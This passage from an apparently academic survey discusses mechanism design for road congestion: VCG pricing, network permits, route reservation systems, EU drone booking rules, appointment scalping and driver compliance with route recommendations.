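Sakai and Kawase write that exact truthfulness in a finite population would require the personalised payments of the VCG mechanism. At a single bottleneck, however, everyone who buys a place at the same time makes the same VCG payment, as do drivers on the same parallel road. Wada and Akamatsu (2013), in *A hybrid implementation mechanism of tradable network permits system*, rely on Leonard's 1983 result that when each person wants one item, VCG payments are the lowest prices at which demand fits supply. The planner could therefore achieve exact truthfulness with an ordinary toll if it collected detailed reports and charged these prices. Slots require less detailed reports.

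Wada and Akamatsu extend this to whole road networks. The planner sells permits that each allow one car through one bottleneck in one time period, and never sells more than the bottleneck can carry. A driver needs a bundle of permits for all the roads on her route. VCG payments require finding the best allocation of bundles, which is again too hard to compute, so they split the task between days.

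Each day the planner fixes how many bundles it will sell for each route and arrival time, so drivers with different trips don't compete with one another and the rest of the problem is easy. Each driver tells a software agent what the bundles are worth to her. Prices start at zero, the agents report which bundles their drivers like best at current prices, and the planner raises the prices of bundles that too many drivers want. The auction stops at the lowest prices that clear the market, so telling the agent the truth is a dominant strategy on that day. The planner then uses the prices to change the number of bundles for the next day. The value of the trips approaches the maximum as the number of drivers grows.

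In a simulation on the Sioux Falls network with 90,150 drivers, the first round of daily adjustments took 59 days. Drivers then proposed better routes and the process resumed, with further rounds ending on days 110, 164 and 232, until the total value was within 0.05% of the maximum. The guarantee assumes that drivers' preferences stay the same throughout this long period and that drivers think only of the current day. A driver who looks ahead could overbid for a route today so that the planner offers more places on it tomorrow. The planner also has to know each driver's origin and destination. Until the quantities settle, prices for different trips need not be consistent, so a driver bound for the square could gain by buying a cheaper bundle to somewhere beyond it.

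Wang, Wada and colleagues, in *Trading mechanisms for bottleneck permits with multiple purchase opportunities*, return to a single bottleneck but sell its permits on several dates before the trip. This makes bidding harder, because a driver who buys today gives up the chance to buy later. In one of their examples, a permit is worth 30 to one driver today and 15 at the next sale, where permits will be free, so she should bid only the difference of 15. Another driver values it at 18 today and 9 later, and bids 9. The first driver gets the only permit on sale and pays 9. (In the printed version she bids the full 30, which gives the same result.)

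Bidding the true difference is a dominant strategy within each sale if drivers know what waiting is worth to them. The value of waiting depends on future prices, which depend on other people's bids. Wang and colleagues tested drivers who guess from past prices, in a simulation with 2,000 drivers and two sales. Guesses based on the last three rounds achieved 94.3% of the best possible value, compared with 77.6% for a single sale. Part of that advantage comes from the design of the test, because the value of a trip changes at random between the sales and two sales let a driver buy when it is higher.

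## From a plan to working roads

Route-assignment rules assume that every driver takes part, reports at the same time as the others, has one account, stays off full roads and drives at the planned speed. A city would have to ensure each of these conditions or find a rule that works without it.

### Keeping drivers off full roads

In the model of Serafino and colleagues, an honest driver has no better open route when the assignment is Pareto optimal, so the planner only has to monitor the roads that fill up. At a bridge, for example, a camera would compare each passing number plate with the list of drivers assigned to cross it. Which roads fill up depends on the drivers' reports, so the city needs a camera on every road that might.

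The planner also has to update the list during the day. If a road has one place left, two drivers who have each missed a turn may both take it, because each counts only the routes assigned to the others.

In the earlier example, a short road takes 10 minutes and a long one takes 15. The short road can carry 60 cars a minute, and the planner assigns it exactly that many. A driver who takes it without being assigned to it saves about five minutes. But the road has no spare capacity, so he delays everyone behind him by a second until the rush ends. If the rush lasts another hour, he delays 3,600 drivers, and their delays add up to an hour. If the planner had assigned only 59 cars a minute, the extra car would delay only the drivers in the next minute, by about 30 seconds in total.

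If the cameras read 90% of plates, a fine worth more than 5.6 minutes of his time will deter him. Without any deterrent, other drivers have the same reason to switch. If a quarter of those assigned the long road take the short one, 70 cars a minute arrive where 60 can pass, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The queue adds five minutes, so the short road is no faster than the long one. *How Does Driver Non-compliance Destroy Traffic Routing Control?* (2023) models this situation on two parallel roads, with a share of compliant drivers that varies over time.

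Cameras on full roads do not catch false destinations. When Ann names the square instead of her home, she holds a valid place on the bridge, so the camera detects no violation. Menelaou, Kolios and colleagues, in *Controlling road congestion via a low-complexity route reservation approach*, suggest following the whole trip, for instance by GPS, and rewarding drivers who comply or penalising those who do not. That would catch Ann when she drives on past the square. But she could stop there and request a second trip home, again at a total cost of 3. So even a planner who tracks every car needs a rule that gives drivers no reason to lie about their destinations, or has to treat successive trips by the same car as one.

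### Booking early and booking too much

Serafino and colleagues assume that all drivers are present at the start, but in a city, requests arrive throughout the day. The obvious solution is to assign routes first come, first served, which is a serial dictatorship in order of booking time. Once a driver has decided when to book, she gains nothing by reporting a false destination, as with any fixed order of drivers.

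Ann can, however, choose when to book. Her trip costs 3 if she books before Ben and 5 if she books after him, so both want to book as soon as the system opens, perhaps before they know their plans. Ann can also reserve the bridge for 7:30, 8:00 and 8:30 and use only one reservation. Unless she cancels the other two in time, the bridge stands empty at those times while other drivers take their ring roads.

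The EU uses a first-come rule for drones in "U-space", airspace where operators have to use digital traffic services. The rule is part of Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023 and whose consolidated text is on EUR-Lex (2026). A flight goes through four steps:

1. The operator sends a service provider the planned path in space and time, with the drone's serial number and the operator's registration number.
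2. The provider accepts the request if the path does not cross that of any flight already authorised. Otherwise it may propose an alternative.
3. When ready to take off, the operator asks the provider to activate the authorisation and waits for confirmation.
4. During the flight, the operator has to stay within set deviation thresholds or request a new authorisation. If the drone strays, the provider alerts its operator and others flying nearby.

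Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority. Providers process requests of equal priority in the order in which they arrive. Several providers may serve the same airspace, so they need arrangements for resolving conflicting requests.

The operator chooses the path, so there is no destination to lie about, but the request also states whether the flight is a special operation, and an operator could move to the front by lying about that. The authorities can at least use the registration number to identify whom to ask, and the activation step shows which authorised flights never took off. But the articles on operators and authorisations set no limit on how early an operator may book and no charge for an unused authorisation, so operators have the same reasons as Ann to book early and frequently.

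Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, describe how a black market can form when free places are valuable. Many public offices give out free appointments online, first come, first served. Firms known as scalpers use software to book slots under invented names as soon as they appear. Once a scalper finds a customer, it cancels the booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's name. People paid up to $500 for appointments at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. The consulates also found that many people did not turn up, although every slot was booked.

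Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting requests for a period such as a day and then allocating the slots by lottery, so that speed no longer matters. A cancelled slot goes into the next day's lottery, so a scalper can't pass it to a customer. In their laboratory experiments, scalpers made persistent profits under the first-come system when demand was high. Under the lottery, fewer than 20% of scalpers were still entering the market in the final round, and they made no profit.

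A nightly lottery for the next day's road space would also remove the reason to book first. The planner would have to hold back some places for trips people decide on in the morning. Drivers could still request trips they may not make, but the planner can partly allow for this by giving out more places than the road has. If one driver in ten independently fails to appear, the planner can give out 1,085 places on a road with room for 1,000 and exceed the capacity on fewer than one day in a hundred. However, absences are often not independent; during a train strike, for example, nearly everyone with a booking will drive.

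### Several accounts for one driver

A lottery gives drivers a reason to enter more than once. If one of n drivers has k accounts and the others have one each, there are n + k − 1 accounts in the draw, and her chance of going first is

k/(n + k − 1).

If one of 100 drivers opens five accounts, her chance of getting any given place in the random order is 5/104, or 4.8%, instead of 1%. Her best position is 17.5 on average, compared with 50.5 if she had one account. If all 100 drivers open five accounts, everyone's chance falls back to 1%, but the planner has 500 requests for 100 trips and sends real drivers on detours around cars that don't exist. A scalper who enters 10,000 invented drivers against 100 real ones has a 99% chance of getting any given place.

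Ordering drivers by registration date avoids this problem if newcomers always join at the end, because a driver's first account then ranks ahead of any she opens later. However, the newest residents always choose last.

VCG payments are vulnerable too, because one driver with two accounts can do alone what Max and Nora did to Lena together. Suppose Otto, like Lena, needs both the bridge and the tunnel, but the ring road costs him only 6 more and her 10 more. If each has one account, Lena gets both crossings. If Otto instead uses two accounts to request one trip that needs only the bridge and another that needs only the tunnel, each to a place that is 10 further by the ring road, he gets both crossings and pays nothing.

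The planner can solve much of this by tying each account to one number plate and each plate to one account. Otto has one car, so the cameras would stop him at one of the two crossings. A scalper could not sell a place reserved for a made-up plate. Hakimov and colleagues' lottery depends on the same kind of check, since without identification a scalper could enter the draw many times and sell the winning slots. A household with two cars would still have two chances.

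### Holding traffic below the critical density

On a real road, the flow of cars rises with density (the number of cars per kilometre) up to a *critical density*. Beyond that point, cars slow down so much that fewer get through, and a congested road can lose up to 15% of its capacity.

The route-reservation system of Menelaou and colleagues is designed to keep every road below its critical density. A control unit divides time into slots and counts the bookings for each road segment in each slot. When a driver requests a trip, the unit looks for the earliest arrival using only segments where one more car would not push the density above the critical value. It may send her a longer way round or tell her to wait before leaving, and it then books her place in every segment on her route. In effect, this is a serial dictatorship in order of request, with trips ranked by arrival time.

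Finding the earliest arrival is NP-complete if drivers may wait only at their origin, so the unit uses a shortcut:

1. Find the best trip as if the driver could also wait at junctions along the way.
2. If the trip includes such waits, delay her departure by the shortest of them and search again.
3. Stop when a trip needs no waiting on the road.

In one of the paper's examples, this method finds a 6-second trip when the best trip takes 4 seconds. A driver given the slower route would gain by leaving it, so serial dictatorship's guarantee that honesty is best does not fully carry over to this method.

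Menelaou and colleagues simulated the system on 1.8 square kilometres of downtown San Francisco, with 99 junctions and 208 single-lane segments. They ran ten simulations with random trips at each of several demand levels, from 1,000 to 8,000 vehicles an hour. The system made little difference up to about 6,000 vehicles an hour. The table gives travel times in seconds at 8,000.

| Method | Mean | Standard deviation |
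| --- | --- | --- |
| Every driver takes the shortest path | 2,163.5 | 2,774.1 |
| Fastest path given expected traffic | 695 | 1,536.8 |
| Reservations | 135.9 | 64.8 |

These figures leave out the time drivers spend waiting to depart. Menelaou and colleagues put the average wait at about 5 minutes, which brings the total with reservations to about 7 minutes, compared with 36 when drivers take the shortest path. The comparison may understate the gain, because it covers only vehicles that arrived before the simulation ended, and many vehicles without reservations did not.

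About 75% of vehicles still took their shortest path at this level of demand, so the system mainly rations departure times. Drivers would therefore compete more over when they can leave than over their route, which makes their place in the booking order even more valuable.

### When travel times are uncertain

The unit works only from the bookings, not from actual traffic. It assumes that every car travels at 40.5 km/h, but the simulated cars brake, accelerate and wait at junctions, so they reach segments at different times than planned. Even so, the area held about 330 vehicles at the busiest times, just under the critical number of about 350, compared with more than 500 without control.

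An error in the critical density can do more harm. When Menelaou and colleagues set the limit at 50% of the density of a complete jam instead of 40%, travel times rose and fewer vehicles finished their trips. At 30%, travel times stayed the same, but drivers waited longer before leaving. A planner who is unsure of the critical density should therefore choose a lower limit.

Assuming a constant speed can give a wrong estimate of how long a vehicle occupies a road segment, as Menelaou, Kolios and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Effective Prediction of Road Segment Occupancy for the Route-Reservation Architecture*. They tested two alternatives, a moving average that gives recent trips more weight and a regression on several variables, and report gains in simulations of San Francisco.

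Errors had little time to build up in these simulations, because the average trip took just over two minutes. A commuter whose 40-minute trip takes 10% longer than planned reaches the last bridge four minutes late, in someone else's slot. The planner must then either turn her away or let the bridge exceed its limit. The drone rules handle this by setting thresholds and requiring anyone who can't keep to them to submit a new request. On a road, a strict threshold would punish honest drivers for bad luck, and a loose one would force the planner to leave more room between bookings.

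On a motorway, the planner can correct errors later, at the ramps. Georgantas, Menelaou and Panayiotou (2021), in *Route Reservation Architecture in Tandem Transportation Networks*, propose queueing vehicles at the start of the motorway and on the ramps whenever another arrival would push the density above its critical value.

### Drivers outside the system

If 20 of the 60 places on a road go to people who don't use the system, the planner has only 40 to assign. Without enforcement, drivers who expect a bad route have a reason to leave the system and take a road that is already full. If cameras keep out every car without a place, joining a serial dictatorship never makes a driver worse off, because the places left at her turn include every place an outsider could use after all members have chosen.

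A planner who can only give advice has to recommend routes that drivers want to take. Yang, Lei and Zhu (2024), in *Adaptive Incentive-Compatible Navigational Route Recommendations in Urban Transportation Networks*, design a system that does this for roads that slow down as traffic increases. It gives each user a probability for each route, chosen so that no user can lower her expected travel time by changing her probabilities. Other drivers pick routes by a standard statistical formula that makes faster routes more likely, and the planner adds their expected traffic to that of the users before computing its advice.

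The simulations covered a small network with 60 users and 50 other drivers, and the Sioux Falls network with 100 users and 200 other drivers. In a further test on Sioux Falls, travel times rose on two roads during the simulation. The table gives the users' total travel time.

| Advice to users | Small network | Sioux Falls | Sioux Falls, two slower roads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currently fastest route for everyone | 2,264.8 | 3,356.4 | 4,265.2 |
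| Random route | 2,076.7 | 3,033.0 | 3,718.1 |
| Their method, ignoring non-users | 2,117.6 | 3,300.3 | 2,762.3 |
| Their method | 2,022.5 | 2,571.7 | 2,759.0 |

Sending all users along the currently fastest route did worse than choosing their routes at random, because they crowded onto the same roads. Ignoring the non-users raised the total on Sioux Falls by 28% in stable conditions but made almost no difference after the two roads slowed down. The full method does not always help everyone. When an accident blocked part of the small network, updating the advice lowered the total from 2,104.8 to 2,100.9 but slightly lengthened the trips of two of the three groups of users.

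The simulations do not test whether people follow advice. Yang and colleagues assume that users comply because they could not expect to do better, and the calculation treats a driver with an equal chance of two routes as half a car on each. Non-users keep their original routes, whereas real drivers would move onto any road that the advice had cleared. Because users will accept only routes that suit them, the planner does not reach the lowest possible total.

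*A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (2025) simulates a central coordinator that tracks all vehicles and intervenes at each junction where one leaves its recommended route. The average trip fell by 23%, from 1,342.9 to 1,029.1 seconds, and the longest fell from 2,129.7 to 1,340.1 seconds. The simulation estimates the benefit of compliance but does not show how many drivers would comply.

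*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) estimates from data how likely each traveller is to follow a recommendation, then chooses the recommendations that should bring traffic closest to the best pattern. Its data do not show which route a traveller takes after rejecting the advice, so the paper has to make an assumption.

Yang and colleagues and Menelaou and colleagues both take every destination as given, so their results don't cover false ones. The invented names at the consulates show that people will make false reports to get scarce free places when they can gain by it. A strategyproof rule removes the gain from lying but, as Li's experiment suggests, may not stop all false reports.
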